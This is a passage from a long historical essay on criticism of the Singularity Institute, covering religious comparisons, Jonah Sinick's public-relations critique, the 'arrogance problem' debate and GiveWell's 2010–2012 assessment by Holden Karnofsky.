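A blogger at The New Atlantis shared Carrico's low opinion of transhumanism and called one of his rants "pretty much spot-on", but disliked the label "Robot Cultists". The blogger wrote that the cult comparison was "not entirely wrong, but mostly" and that constantly using the label made Carrico sound as insular as his targets.

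The blogger also objected that transhumanists were more interested in biological enhancement than in robots and AI. That may be a fair defence of transhumanists in general, but not of the institute, which focused mostly on AI. Readers of the post disagreed about how much even the wider movement depended on AI. One said that without AI "the party is over". Another, who hoped that future doctors would revive him after he had been frozen, replied that AI was a delusion and that he could manage without it.

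Whether the institute's circle behaved like a cult is a separate question, since people can hold strange beliefs and treat one another perfectly well.

### Objections that need no theology

Many people rejected the Singularity for reasons unrelated to religion. The Daily Omnivore's *Rapture of the Nerds* (2012) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who said in 2008 that being able to imagine a future is no evidence that it is likely. He mentioned domed cities and jet-pack commuting, which people imagined when he was a child but which never arrived. Geraci lists several contributors to *IEEE Spectrum*, including the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thought talk of a Singularity was very premature.

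The computer scientist Nick Szabo, some of whose friends had joined the movement, called the Singularity "basically a religious idea", but only in a single sentence of a long blog post about engineering and economics. He argued that growth that looks exponential always flattens out eventually, because physics limits how much matter anyone can compute with. He also thought that specialized machines would outcompete any general intelligence in the marketplace, for the same reason that modern economies run on specialized workers.

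Szabo's third argument was that a program learning by trial and error inside a simulation can discover only what the simulation gets right, and simulations of most of the world are poor. He pointed to John Koza, who had spent about twenty years getting computers to evolve inventions. Szabo counted about twenty useful ones, most of them in electronics, which is easy to simulate.

Szabo's readers replied that the physical limits are so far above present computers that they might as well not exist, and that a company like Google had every reason to want a machine that could answer any question. The first reply seems right as applied to the institute, whose argument works even if growth eventually flattens out, provided that this happens well above the human level. Szabo's arguments about specialization and learning are more damaging, because they give reasons to doubt that anyone would build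 a general intelligence at all. Readers can assess all of these arguments without deciding whether Szabo's friends were religious.

Stross moved closer to the religious charge over time. He argued against the Singularity in 2011, but in the 2012 conversation he called himself "a skeptic, not a hater" and said it would be "kind of cool" if everyone really did upload to a machine heaven. By *dude you broke the future* (2018), he had decided that "if it looks like a religion it's probably a religion".

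He also had a practical reason. He saw little sign that self-directed, human-like machines were coming or that many people wanted them. He said the world was instead getting self-optimizing tools that nobody could understand and that resembled a human mind about as much as a Boeing 737 resembles a seagull. Yudkowsky offered Horgan much the same comparison, but he would see a self-optimizing tool that nobody understands as a reason to worry.

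### What a resemblance can show

Hughes accepts that a claim can sound religious and still be true. He points out that fear of an apocalypse was entirely reasonable during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also discusses the alarm before the year 2000 about old software that stored years as two digits. Some Christians saw the problem as a sign of the end times, while engineers rewrote the software. Many analysts think this work prevented serious failures, though they still argue about whether it was worth the cost.

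The resemblance to religion can help explain why people believe something, and that affects how much weight an outsider should give their belief. Suppose that clever people raise a certain kind of alarm in 60 percent of the cases where the danger is real and in 6 percent of the cases where it isn't. Hearing the alarm should then multiply a listener's odds that the danger is real by ten. But if the alarm fits a story people have always found attractive, with ruin on one side and paradise on the other, and they therefore raise it in 30 percent of the cases where there is no danger, hearing it should only double those odds.

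These numbers are invented, but the principle is general. The more readily people believe a story when it is false, the less we learn from their belief. If they would believe it just as readily whether it was true or false, we learn nothing. Their belief would count against the story only if they were less likely to believe it when it was true than when it was false, and nobody in this dispute argued that. So the comparison with religion gave outsiders a reason to discount the confidence of the institute's admirers, but not to reject any step in the institute's argument that they could check for themselves.

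A sceptic could reasonably start from the record of such predictions, since Miller's dates and all the others passed without the predicted end. But the strength of that evidence depends heavily on which predictions are counted. Hughes separates the fear of a nuclear war that could end civilization from the fear of a prophesied supernatural event. People can study how bombs and missiles work, and they could also examine the mechanism the institute described, even if they ended up rejecting it. Moreover, no record of human extinction predictions could include a correct one, because nobody would be left to write it down.

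Some parts of the resemblance are also more suspicious than others. If a machine can be far more intelligent than people, it would unsurprisingly have enormous power, so that part of the story reveals little about the people who tell it. The beliefs they add without support from their argument reveal more. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whom Hughes cites, and Grossman, at the Summit, both noticed that people who predict an electronic afterlife mostly expect it within their own lifetimes. This criticism applies more to Kurzweil, with his date of 2045, than to Yudkowsky.

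The charge is stronger against the institute's belief in its own importance. Even if dangerous superintelligence was coming, a charity with four full-time employees was not necessarily the right group to deal with it. Believing that it was would flatter its staff and donors, and people in small movements often believe the same about themselves. A donor who accepted everything the institute said about AI still needed evidence that the institute could help.

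## Sympathetic critics who thought its public statements did harm

Jonah Sinick agreed with the Singularity Institute that far too few people took the risk of human extinction seriously. In August 2010 he wrote on LessWrong that the institute was adding to the problem, and that donating to it might do more harm than good.

Sinick was a graduate student in pure mathematics who posted as multifoliaterose. He knew the site's ideas well and liked many of them. That same month a commenter called Jonah S., presumably Sinick, recommended LessWrong's essays on "shut up and multiply" on GiveWell's blog. This is the principle that you should add up the lives at stake even when the answer feels wrong. He also sided with a reader there who asked what would happen if a charity working against extinction ended up causing it.

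### How a speaker can damage a cause

In *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), Sinick argued that an unbelievable claim, whether or not it is true, makes listeners think less of whoever made it. If they know that the speaker also campaigns against extinction, they think less of that cause too. The reaction is strongest when the speaker seems to be after status. It then spreads to people who never heard the claim, because they don't want to be associated with a subject that sounds ridiculous.

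Sinick's main example was an answer Yudkowsky gave in a January 2010 video. Yudkowsky said that if a meteorite hit him, Michael Vassar would take responsibility for "seeing the planet through to safety", and a colleague, Marcello Herreshoff, would have the job of recognizing another Yudkowsky if one turned up. He added, "at present I don't know of any other person who could do that". Sinick thought people would easily take this as a claim that Yudkowsky's work was worth more to humanity than almost anyone else's, which they had no way to check even if it was true.

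Sinick concluded that Yudkowsky had increased the risk of extinction by saying such things, and that donating to the institute would on balance increase it further. He acknowledged that reasonable people could disagree. He advised donors to withhold their money and tell the institute they would give if and only if it made its staff more careful about claims that outsiders would find incredible. He also called Yudkowsky admirable and attributed the problem to social naivety.

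Airedale, a donor and former visiting fellow, took the meteorite remark differently, to mean that very few people had the ability to do Yudkowsky's work and fewer still wanted to spend their lives on it. Vassar was not an expert in designing a Friendly AI, so Airedale reasoned that Yudkowsky must have been talking about willingness as well as talent. This reading is plausible, but a listener would have to know who Vassar is to reach it, which rather supports Sinick.

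### Whether the losses outweighed the gains

Carl Shulman accepted that the institute had done some damage to the cause but thought its overall effect was positive. Sinick had corresponded with Vassar, and understood him to think that anyone put off by Yudkowsky's remarks was too irrational to be worth having. Sinick warned that he might have misunderstood, and invited Vassar to state his position publicly.

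If that was Vassar's view, it was a poor one. A busy mathematician can't investigate every stranger who says the world is in danger, and it is reasonable to screen out the boastful ones, since cranks tend to boast. Using this filter isn't irrational, even though it will sometimes reject someone who is right.

Shulman's view is harder to dismiss. Suppose that 100 mathematicians hear of Yudkowsky, that 5 become interested in the risk from AI and that 20 decide it is nonsense. Most of those 20 would never have thought about the subject otherwise. If only two of them would have become interested by some better route, the cause has gained five people and lost two. These figures are invented, and different ones would support Sinick's view, particularly if the two were much more able than the five. But the number of people who dismissed Yudkowsky is, by itself, poor evidence of how much harm he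 did.

Sinick argued that donors should attach his condition to their donations even if Shulman was right. That would work only if the institute met it. Otherwise, donors would be withholding money from an organization that, in Shulman's view, was doing good.

A LessWrong commenter called JRMayne disliked Yudkowsky's statements even more than Sinick did, but was glad that Yudkowsky made them. The statements lowered his estimate of what the institute could achieve, and he considered this useful to know before giving money. He said he would not donate if Yudkowsky stopped, "because it appears he'll still be thinking those things". This complicates Sinick's criticism, because if the remarks revealed poor judgment, better public relations would have helped the institute by hiding this from donors.

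### Alexander Kruel's question

Sinick began when he did partly because Alexander Kruel, who wrote as XiXiDu, had just asked on LessWrong, "Should I believe what the SIAI claims?" Kruel was donating to the institute. He could follow many of its arguments individually, but he couldn't tell whether they had any foundation as a whole. Sinick's *Other Existential Risks* (2010) quotes Kruel describing a complicated framework of estimates that support one another, which he says he would call "a castle in the air" in German. Kruel asked for the data behind the estimates. He also asked why people who knew the subject, such as Vernor Vinge and Robin Hanson, weren't as alarmed as Yudkowsky.

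The institute's case has about five steps. If each has an 80 percent chance of being right, given the ones before it, the conclusion has about a 33 percent chance. If each has a 95 percent chance, the conclusion has about a 77 percent chance. A layman who can't tell an 80 percent step from a 95 percent one can't say whether the conclusion is likely.

Yudkowsky was busy preparing for that year's Summit and asked other readers to find the relevant links. He told Kruel to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and give everything to the charity that came out highest. This is sound advice for a small donor who knows the probabilities, but Kruel had written because he didn't know them.

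Yudkowsky was blunter about the other experts. He said Kruel should read Yudkowsky's essays on quantum mechanics and discuss them with his clever friends, and would then see that those friends and his favourite science fiction writers were "not remotely close to the rationality standards of Less Wrong".

Sinick read this as an argument from authority and answered with the example of Alexander Grothendieck, one of the greatest mathematicians of the twentieth century. In 1970 Grothendieck left his research institute and founded an ecological group to help save the human species, but he was hopeless at politics and once needed a colleague to explain what a runoff election was. Sinick added that if brilliance did count, other people had more of it than Yudkowsky, such as Mikhail Gromov, who had won the Abel Prize in mathematics. Gromov was worried about extinction too, but he feared that the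 world would run out of soil and water.

One reader objected that the institute claimed to be rational, which is different from being clever. That may be so, but rationality is harder for a layperson to check. A layperson can look up who has won the Abel Prize in mathematics, but only Yudkowsky and his readers were offering to vouch for his rationality.

Sinick also wanted the institute to compare the risk from AI numerically with other risks before claiming that AI was the best thing for it to work on. As far as he knew, it had never published such a comparison. He thought the institute could credibly make the claim, but not with confidence.

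Shulman replied with reasons, including that the time left until 2100 was one and a half times as long as the whole history of AI, and that cheaper computers let researchers run more experiments. Sinick thanked him and said he was glad to be "finally" getting some engagement on the point. He wasn't persuaded yet, but a staff member's short, specific answer had done more for his opinion of the institute than Yudkowsky's remark about Kruel's friends.

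Kruel later put his question to AI researchers. Years later, people were still arguing about how much to trust Yudkowsky. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers in the field, though its author later conceded that the post doesn't support this claim well enough.

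### "Delusions of grandeur"

Sinick's next post, *The Importance of Self-Doubt* (2010), was more personal. He wrote that most people he knew outside LessWrong who had heard of Yudkowsky thought Yudkowsky suffered from "extreme delusions of grandeur". Sinick himself had believed as a schoolboy that God had chosen him to save the human race, so he felt he knew how someone could develop such delusions. JRMayne had accused Yudkowsky of thinking himself the most important person in history, and Yudkowsky had replied without denying it. Sinick asked him for a denial and took his silence as confirmation.

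This was weak evidence, since people ignore questions on the internet for many reasons. After Airedale pointed him to an essay in which Yudkowsky admitted doubts about his own abilities, Sinick added a note saying he was now much less sure.

Vladimir Nesov, who was trying to work on Friendly AI himself, gave the most careful reply. He began with three assumptions about the world: it is in danger, a Friendly AI is possible and would help to save it, and most people's work does nothing towards this. If these are true, anyone who contributes even a little to building a Friendly AI is doing something more important than most people are. The only further claim needed about the person is that they contribute. Nesov did think that Yudkowsky overrated his technical ability, but that alone wouldn't make it a delusion for Yudkowsky to think his work important.

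Sinick agreed with almost all of this. But Nesov was defending the belief that one's work matters more than most people's, which is much more modest than the belief JRMayne had attributed to Yudkowsky. Nesov's reply also doesn't help with public relations, because a listener who doesn't accept the claims about the world will still hear only the boast.

Sinick published a fourth post two days later, on the institute's transparency, and by October he regarded the whole series as partly a failure. In *Reflections on a Personal Public Relations Failure* he lists eight mistakes. He had started during the Summit, when the staff were too busy to answer, and some supporters took the timing for an ambush. He had offered almost no praise, had written the later posts while upset, and hadn't shown anyone at the institute a draft. He had also compared the institute with charities for the developing world,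 which convinced many readers that he just preferred those charities. When he finally talked at length with Shulman, he found that he had "crucial misconceptions" about what the institute did, and he came to see some of its work as very valuable.

He still thought some of what the staff had done was harmful, and he still had very little confidence that Yudkowsky and a dozen colleagues could build a Friendly AI by themselves. In 2014 he withdrew more of his criticism. Readers in 2010 who disliked how he wrote had dismissed much of what he said, which fits his own theory rather well.

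Nesov had objected that appearing less confident than you are is lying. Sinick answered that a writer can sound less confident without deceiving anyone by giving his reasons before his conclusion. This is fine as writing advice, but it doesn't cover the meteorite remark, where the problem was the conclusion itself.

### The "arrogance problem"

In January 2012 the institute's own director, Luke Muehlhauser, posted *The Singularity Institute's Arrogance Problem* on LessWrong, asking readers for the worst examples of the institute's arrogance and for advice on what to do. Some readers had taken an earlier post of his as bragging, though he had meant it to show what rationality had done for him.

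He quoted a friend who explained that mathematicians and Caltech undergraduates have a taboo against praising oneself and expect people to be judged by their results. Yudkowsky claimed great mathematical ability but had no technical papers, so mathematicians took his manner as a sign that he didn't know the field. The friend had held off donating partly for this reason, until meeting someone from the institute in person.

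More than 300 comments followed. Many people told the institute to publish more. One commenter doubted that publishing more would change anyone's behaviour, and a long-standing donor replied that the lack of papers was one of the main reasons he sometimes wondered whether to keep giving.

Yudkowsky challenged readers to find where he had called himself a mathematical genius. He suspected that people were instinctively alarmed by anyone "trying to accomplish goals beyond your social status" and made up the evidence afterwards. Kruel responded with a list of quotations. In one, Yudkowsky recalled leaving an AI conference early because the ordinary researchers there were so far below the famous ones. Muehlhauser asked whether the quoted statements were false, and other readers replied that this was beside the point. Sinick had said much the same in 2010.

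The comments also contained evidence that a person's work in one area can add to his credibility in another. Yudkowsky was writing a very popular Harry Potter fan fiction, and one reader had found it "incredibly useful" for getting people his own age to listen to arguments about extinction. Another reader had a friend who wanted to punch the story's hero in the face, but she was still reading at chapter 17.

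### What would have settled it

Both sides relied mostly on people they happened to know. Sinick knew mathematicians, and in the 2012 discussion he admitted that academics are unusually strict about modesty and that he had been "off-base" to that extent. The staff mainly met people who had liked the institute enough to turn up. The two clearest cases of arrogance or a thin record putting donations at risk come from people who did donate. Anyone put off for good had little reason to explain why on LessWrong. In the comments on *How to improve the public perception of the SIAI and LW?*, a reader raised this problem about people who came to the site through the fan fiction, looked around and never returned. He thought they were probably important but didn't know whether anyone could estimate their number.

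Researchers could have tested part of the argument fairly cheaply with an experiment on three groups of graduate students in mathematics or computer science. One group would get nothing, another would get the institute's short paper on the risk, and the last would get the same paper along with the meteorite remark. A month later, the researchers would ask all the students how seriously they took the risk and offer them further reading. If Sinick's mechanism is right, the students who saw the remark should be less interested than those who saw only the paper. If he is also right that such talk does net harm, they should be less interested than the students who got nothing, which would be a much stronger result. About 120 students per group would usually be enough to detect the difference if 30 percent of one group and 15 percent of another accepted the reading.

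Even so, an average over a few hundred students could miss what mattered most to the institute, which depended on a handful of people. One donor like Thiel or one very good mathematician could outweigh everyone else in the sample. To judge Shulman's claim, someone would have had to ask the people already working on the problem or funding it how they had become involved, and whether they would have done so without Yudkowsky.

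## GiveWell's assessment of the organization, 2010 to 2012

Jonah Sinick and the other forum critics knew the institute mainly from what its people said in public. Holden Karnofsky also asked the staff how they were spending the institute's money.

### From a blog post to an interview

GiveWell usually looked at charities in fields such as international aid, where evaluators can check whether a programme has worked before. Its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute anyway, and in June 2010 Karnofsky answered on GiveWell's blog with a short, provisional no. He liked the people around the institute, partly because many of them thought hard about how to do the most good, and he planned to attend that year's Summit to learn more.

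One reader objected that GiveWell's standard methods couldn't handle a problem like Friendly AI, and Karnofsky agreed. His more specific worry, which he explained in the comments that August, was that the arguments he heard for charities that fight extinction would have sounded just as good whatever the charity proposed and whoever worked there. He trusted projects more if they expected a visible result in the short or medium term, because somebody could check for it. Much of his work over the next two years was an attempt to find such a check for the institute.

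In February 2011 Karnofsky interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the visiting fellows programme, with a few others in the room. They told him that, besides research and the push for academic papers, the institute was doing "evangelism", which meant getting more people interested and laying the groundwork for a team to build a Friendly AI. They said Yudkowsky was going to a conference on AGI at Google to make contacts for such a team, and Vassar's panel on subjects like diet was meant to show that some people are better than others at making sense of the world.

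Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would let the institute do substantially more. Its representatives said they had no immediate plans for more money, though they were thinking about better places to live and work. He took this to mean that the institute wasn't yet asking GiveWell to send it new donors. He still wanted to know whether to tell existing donors that the institute was a "hold", meaning that they should keep giving but nobody new should start, or a "sell", meaning that nobody should give.

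Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell already accepted much of what the institute believed, including that an unfriendly AI could wipe out humanity and that a Friendly one, if it came first, would do enormous good. His intuition was that the institute's work wouldn't help, but he gave this little weight because he knew so little about AI. So he looked at what people who ought to know more thought of the institute. The famous ones mostly ignored it, and those he knew personally tended to disagree with it for the same reasons he did.

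He wanted an achievement he could call "impressive", by which he meant "something that many have tried to do but few have succeeded at". He suggested patents, commercially viable inventions, and publications in some field other than philosophy. The mission didn't strictly require any of these, but he thought that people with rare insight should be able to produce something of the kind, and that trying to do so would hold them accountable to more than their own intuitions.

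The staff called this a fair view for an outsider. They blamed their thin record partly on changes of direction. Yudkowsky's programming language, Flare, could have been impressive, but he had decided it solved the wrong problem. They resisted developing commercial inventions because general knowledge about building AGI might help somebody else build an unsafe one first. Karnofsky replied that speech recognition and translation were surely harmless, and they didn't pursue the point further.

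The staff's caution made sense given what they believed, but it made the group hard to assess, because outsiders could not tell whether it was holding back dangerous discoveries or had made none.

The institute's staff cited Jaan Tallinn, who they said had spent several days going around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to their ideas and had found none. Karnofsky said that a conversation with Tallinn might change his mind, and by May, according to both men's record, they were arguing by phone. Karnofsky was not persuaded. In January 2012 he told a reader of GiveWell's blog that he still stood by everything in his 2010 post. He added that the institute had since implied that it could use more money after all, but had shown no interest in explaining how.

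### Who spoke for the institute

During the institute's fundraiser at the end of 2011, a LessWrong reader recommended the interview to anyone thinking of donating, which started a quarrel. Louie Helm, the institute's new director of development, said that calling it an interview with the institute was "a complete lie". He said Murray was a visitor running a summer programme for students, and compared interviewing him to asking a random boy scout about the finances of the Boy Scouts of America. Helm also said that Karnofsky had himself chosen Murray because they both came from New York, and that no leader or board member had seen the notes before they were published.

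The notes contradict the last part. According to their opening paragraph, Murray and Amy Willey, the chief operating officer, made comments and corrections. Karnofsky also printed a figure that Willey had emailed him, $631,794 in gross receipts for 2009. He now added that he had asked Vassar whom to meet, that Vassar had arranged the meeting with Murray, and that both Vassar and Willey had sent corrections. Helm, who had joined the staff in September 2011, seven months after the interview, thanked him and admitted that he hadn't known any of this.

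Helm was partly right about Murray, who was not one of the four full-time employees. Muehlhauser, by then the director, also thought that Murray's answers were problematic and misrepresented the institute, and he may have been right. But the president had sent Karnofsky to Murray, and the president and the chief operating officer had both read the answers, so if the one about funding was wrong, they had allowed it. As an outsider, Karnofsky could hardly have done more to find out the institute's views.

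Muehlhauser pointed donors to newer material, including a strategic plan and a list of projects on the donation page. A friendly reader noticed that the first project on the list was the Summit, which already paid for itself, and the second was a new website, so it was still unclear what additional donations would fund.

Helm also complained that GiveWell's methods would have led it to oppose the eradication of smallpox. He credited this argument to Carl Shulman, who promptly corrected him. Shulman had objected to some of Karnofsky's worked examples because they assumed from the start that hardly any charity could be vastly better than a typical one. The success against smallpox shows that this assumption is wrong. Shulman had never claimed GiveWell would have turned down smallpox eradication, although he did think Karnofsky paid too much attention to whether an idea felt absurd.

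### What GiveWell endorsed

By 2012 GiveWell had started GiveWell Labs, which could consider any kind of charity, so GiveWell could no longer say the institute fell outside its scope. On 11 May that year Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He posted it only on LessWrong because he believed everyone who cared would see it there.

GiveWell's official position was only that it did not plan to recommend the institute at the time. Karnofsky's colleagues agreed with that conclusion but had not necessarily considered each of his reasons, and he asked readers to attribute the reasons to him alone. He used only information that the institute had made public. Sinick and Alexander Kruel were among those who read a draft, though Karnofsky warned that this didn't mean they agreed with it.

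Muehlhauser also read a draft and told Karnofsky that the complaints were "either correct (especially re: past organizational competence)" or incorrect but not yet answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this as a significant point in the institute's favour.

In the first half of the post he argued that a supposedly Friendly AI would be extremely dangerous, that the institute had overlooked a safer kind of software, and that its picture of the future was too specific to be likely. In the second half he asked whether the institute's staff were the right people to back. A charity that hands out bed nets can point to earlier programmes that worked, but the institute was attempting something nobody had done, so he had to rely on his impression of its competence. He knew this might seem personal, but he went ahead because he believed the staff would much rather hear the whole truth than have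 him spare their feelings, and he said that this belief was high praise.

Muehlhauser published his full reply on 10 July, and Karnofsky answered in the comments.

### Arguments and endorsements

Karnofsky's first complaint about the organization followed from the first half of the post. He had read most of the institute's very large output and had never found a clear response to any of his three objections. Since one of the institute's main goals was to make people aware of the danger from AI, this suggested to him that it was bad at something central to its job.

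Muehlhauser agreed in part. He cited the writer Chris Hallquist, who had tried to write about Yudkowsky's debate with Robin Hanson and found that Yudkowsky's points were "not clearly articulated at all". But clear writing took time, money, and clever people willing to work for a charity's salary, and there were a great many objections to answer. Yudkowsky had observed that every critic seemed to have his own obvious solution to the problem of Friendly AI, and few shared Karnofsky's.

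That excuses the institute for missing any particular objection. It is a less convincing explanation for the general lack of clarity, because the institute had found time to write more than a million words on other subjects in the Sequences alone.

Muehlhauser also thought that the Sequences and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter story had raised more awareness of the risk than many precise academic papers would have. He may well have been right, but Karnofsky was asking about the quality of the arguments, and a popular story can also draw readers to a weak argument.

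Karnofsky's second complaint was that too few impressive people publicly endorsed the institute. He expected more of them to do so if its claims were as important as it said and it argued them well. Supporters had cited Peter Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, but Karnofsky had watched both men speak at Summits and suspected that they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which fits badly with the belief that AGI will be a catastrophe by default. Kurzweil seemed to expect safety to come from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky wrote that they perhaps supported the institute because they liked the Summit or ambitious technology. A clear public statement from either of them supporting the institute's actual arguments would have shifted his view somewhat.

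Muehlhauser conceded that this criticism was "generally true". The institute had three celebrity endorsements on its new donation page, but he was prouder that Russell and Norvig's textbook discussed Friendly AI while ignoring the older and much larger academic field of machine ethics. When explaining why there weren't more endorsements, he said that to his knowledge the institute hadn't tried very hard to get them.

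This is odd, because the staff told Karnofsky in the 2011 interview that they were already working to gain more prestigious affiliations. Either they had made little effort since then or their new director didn't know about their work.

The textbook was better evidence than the celebrities because its authors knew the field. But a textbook covers many ideas that its authors don't hold, and even an author who took the danger seriously might have no opinion about whether this charity could reduce it. Karnofsky needed endorsements of the charity's ability to do so, and neither side produced one.

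### Feedback and rationality

Karnofsky's next criticism was what he called resistance to feedback loops. A business that makes something useless soon runs out of customers, but a charity can fail for years without finding out, so he liked charities that set themselves tests they might fail. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* he welcomed the institute's new strategic plan and monthly updates, but the only measures he could find in them were basic, like "design a new website", or vague, like "publish more papers". He had also not seen the institute admit that it had so far fallen short. It seemed to him to care more about people naturally drawn to it than about people it had yet to convince.

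He again proposed harmless inventions that could make money. In 2011 the staff had worried that such work might be dangerous. This time Muehlhauser objected that they had thought about it many times and that it would mostly distract them from the mission. He accepted the general principle but said it was hard to apply to long-range forecasting, where the result may take thirty years to arrive.

Muehlhauser then weakened his own case by bringing up the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford University under the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He said it did the same kind of forecasting and had plenty of peer-reviewed publications and some major awards. This showed that such work could win outside recognition in less than thirty years. Muehlhauser could fairly have replied that a university group has advantages in getting published. Elsewhere in his reply, he argued that the Singularity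 Institute's independence let it do stranger research and hire less conventional people.

Karnofsky's proposed test wasn't ideal either. Selling good translation software shows that a firm can hire engineers, but not that it can foresee what a superhuman machine will do. But he had offered several alternatives and was open to others.

The fourth criticism probably upset LessWrong readers most. Karnofsky thought that the institute's staff and supporters believed themselves to be unusually rational without good evidence. People kept referring him to the Sequences. He had read nearly all of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little, but he thought they showed only that Yudkowsky could write about rationality, just as good essays on basketball would show only that their author could write about basketball.

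Holden Karnofsky took his preferred standard of rationality from Yudkowsky, who had warned readers to be careful whenever they defined the rationalist as anyone other than the person "smiling from on top of a giant heap of utility". Karnofsky thought the best evidence of rationality would be successful companies, prestigious awards, clear innovations, or wealth and power, and the institute's people had less of these than he would expect from anyone qualified to train others. He also thought that overrating its own rationality harmed the institute's work. When outsiders rejected its arguments, the institute often seemed to conclude that they were less rational instead of improving the arguments. It also seemed to choose its staff and advisers too much from people who already agreed with it, and to trust its untested theories too much.

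Muehlhauser said that Karnofsky was misusing the word "rationality". Psychologists who measure rationality find that it predicts success in life only weakly. Muehlhauser said that inheriting a billion dollars or being born with an excellent work ethic would lead to success more reliably. Yudkowsky's warning meant that you should never have to envy someone else's choices, though you may still envy their money.

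Karnofsky still believed that rationality strongly, though not perfectly, predicts success among people who have had an education and don't have to worry about their basic needs. Muehlhauser replied that the studies he had in mind were of privileged Westerners, and wondered whether Karnofsky was measuring something else. A commenter thought he was. Psychologists test for obvious errors, such as letting the spin of a wheel influence your guess about how many African countries belong to the United Nations, but such errors hardly ever make someone's life go wrong. The commenter thought Karnofsky was unusually good at avoiding a more practical kind of error, and that this was a large part of why GiveWell had done better than the institute.

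If Muehlhauser was right about the studies, then a lack of impressive achievements is weak evidence of how rational the staff were. But the institute's side had claimed that the institute was more rational than other people, and this defence also removes the easiest way to prove that, which is to point to achievements.

Muehlhauser conceded most of the points that mattered to a donor. He thought the staff were generally more rational than most people but had often overestimated how rational they were, himself included, and that the institute's leaders had at many times been "pretty irrational" about running it. In May, in the comments under Karnofsky's post, he had been harsher, saying that the institute had for years neglected basic tasks that any handbook for charities describes. He blamed "a gap in general rationality". The staff had given their own need to become more rational as a reason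 to help launch the Center for Applied Rationality.

### Goals and activities

Karnofsky's fifth criticism was that the institute wanted to build a Friendly AI, or at least develop the theory for one, but spent most of its time on other work. Its core staff wrote LessWrong posts and trained people in rationality, and Yudkowsky was working on popular books. None of this seemed to advance the theory or reach the people most likely to build AGI. This work might make sense if a more rational public would eventually support the cause, but then the institute had even more reason to test whether its own views came from superior rationality. Karnofsky also mentioned the 2009 theft as a failure of hiring or financial controls.

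Muehlhauser thought the question about activities was easy to answer. He said a serious Friendly AI team would need at least a few million dollars a year and a supply of brilliant mathematicians who cared about the risk. The institute had lacked both until very recently, so it had first built a movement through LessWrong, the Harry Potter story and the Summit. The people he said the Summit had brought in included Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and the philosopher David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the Singularity.

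This is a reasonable strategy, and it fits what the staff had said in 2011 about laying the groundwork. Its weakness is that almost anything popular can count as building a movement. To show that the strategy was working, the institute would have needed to say how many donors and mathematicians it expected to gain and by when, not just name two people, however good they were.

Karnofsky's response was more general, but it also covered most of the earlier points. He saw three possible missions for the institute: building a Friendly AI, developing a theory that other builders could use, or reducing the risks from AGI in whatever way seemed best. He granted that several of his criticisms were weaker if the mission was the third, broadest one. But he argued that a broad mission requires donors to have great confidence in the team, because it is harder to see who else is attempting it and what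 the charity has delivered. Muehlhauser had cited the Sequences, the Harry Potter story and the Summit as achievements. Karnofsky had enjoyed all three, but they didn't give him that confidence.

Muehlhauser wanted to show that the institute did well against the very few other groups working on the danger from AI, whereas Karnofsky compared it with every organization that asks for donations. Karnofsky's comparison is clearly the right one for a donor who might otherwise buy bed nets, but if a donor is already determined to spend the money on AI risk, it doesn't matter that a charity in another field has a more impressive team.

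Wei Dai, a LessWrong contributor whom Karnofsky had quoted in the May post, asked Karnofsky to describe an organization that would pass his test for the broad mission. Dai also asked how likely such an organization was to appear within five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money instead. Muehlhauser said he would like to hear the answer too.

### Why withholding money might help

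In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky did more than decline to recommend the institute. Given its finances, he thought withholding money would probably serve its own mission better than donating. In the terms of the 2011 interview, he settled on "sell", though he didn't want to take this to the extreme. He found it easier to argue that the institute should have some money than that it should have as much as it did.

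His main reason was that if donors give to an organization only because no one else is working on the problem, it has little incentive to improve and others have little incentive to start a better one. He suggested that donors put their money into a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends grants to charities later, and include "existential risk" in its name so that people could see the money was available. He also believed that the institute's approach to AI might increase the danger, but he intended his argument about incentives to hold even if that belief was wrong.

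Muehlhauser thought it would be easier to reform the institute than to replace it, because it had already attracted donors, attention and talent and had learned how to run a charity whose cause sounds like science fiction. He admitted that its reputation had also suffered somewhat. He said the institute was improving quickly, but that improvement costs money and doesn't excite donors. In May, however, he had told Yudkowsky that a lack of money was not the reason many of the institute's improvements were overdue, which supports Karnofsky's side. He had added that money was what the institute needed now.

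Muehlhauser and Karnofsky did settle one small point. Muehlhauser had warned that the company running a donor-advised fund may legally ignore the donor's wishes. Karnofsky doubted that Vanguard, Schwab or Fidelity would ever do so, and Muehlhauser agreed after looking into it.

Karnofsky hoped for one of three results. Somebody might change his mind, and he would then probably try to raise money for the institute. The institute might accept the criticism and improve within a few years. Or it might fail to change and lose support, which would free the money for other uses. He thought any of these would be good for the mission. He also thought most of the institute's supporters cared more about the mission than about the institute, an attitude he considered far too rare among charities.

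He admired the staff's sincere wish to help the world and the value they placed on being right over being conventional or polite. He had never dealt with Yudkowsky but greatly enjoyed his writing. He singled out Muehlhauser and Helm as an improvement in openness and in willingness to test their own rationality. Helm had accused him of publishing a lie only months earlier. He expected some improvement in the coming years, but the new leaders had been there too briefly for him to judge them, so he based his assessment on the organization's record. He also considered reducing the risk of extinction a promising cause and planned to study it further at GiveWell Labs.

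Holden Karnofsky wrote that comments on his post were unlikely to persuade him, because there would be too many to read. But he promised to consider carefully up to 50,000 words of argument that the institute's executive director or a majority of its board had approved for publication. The limit gave the institute a reason to choose its best material, and the approval meant it could not later disown what it had sent. Stronger achievements or endorsements might also change his mind. After reading the replies from Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky, he still didn't recommend the institute, though he said he was continuing to follow its progress.

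## The case made by donors and supporters

Of the institute's donors, Karnofsky most valued the opinion of Jaan Tallinn, who had programmed computers for most of his life. He and Tallinn talked by phone on 10 May 2011 and argued by email until 24 June. Dario Amodei, who later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call.

### Tallinn's reasons

Karnofsky began by asking whether the institute had produced papers or tools that were likely to help make AI friendly. Tallinn admitted that he knew little about its research and credited it mainly with pointing out the problem. He had first heard of the problem from the institute, and the AI developers he talked to often didn't know about it. He later added that when they did know, it was often because of the institute's work.

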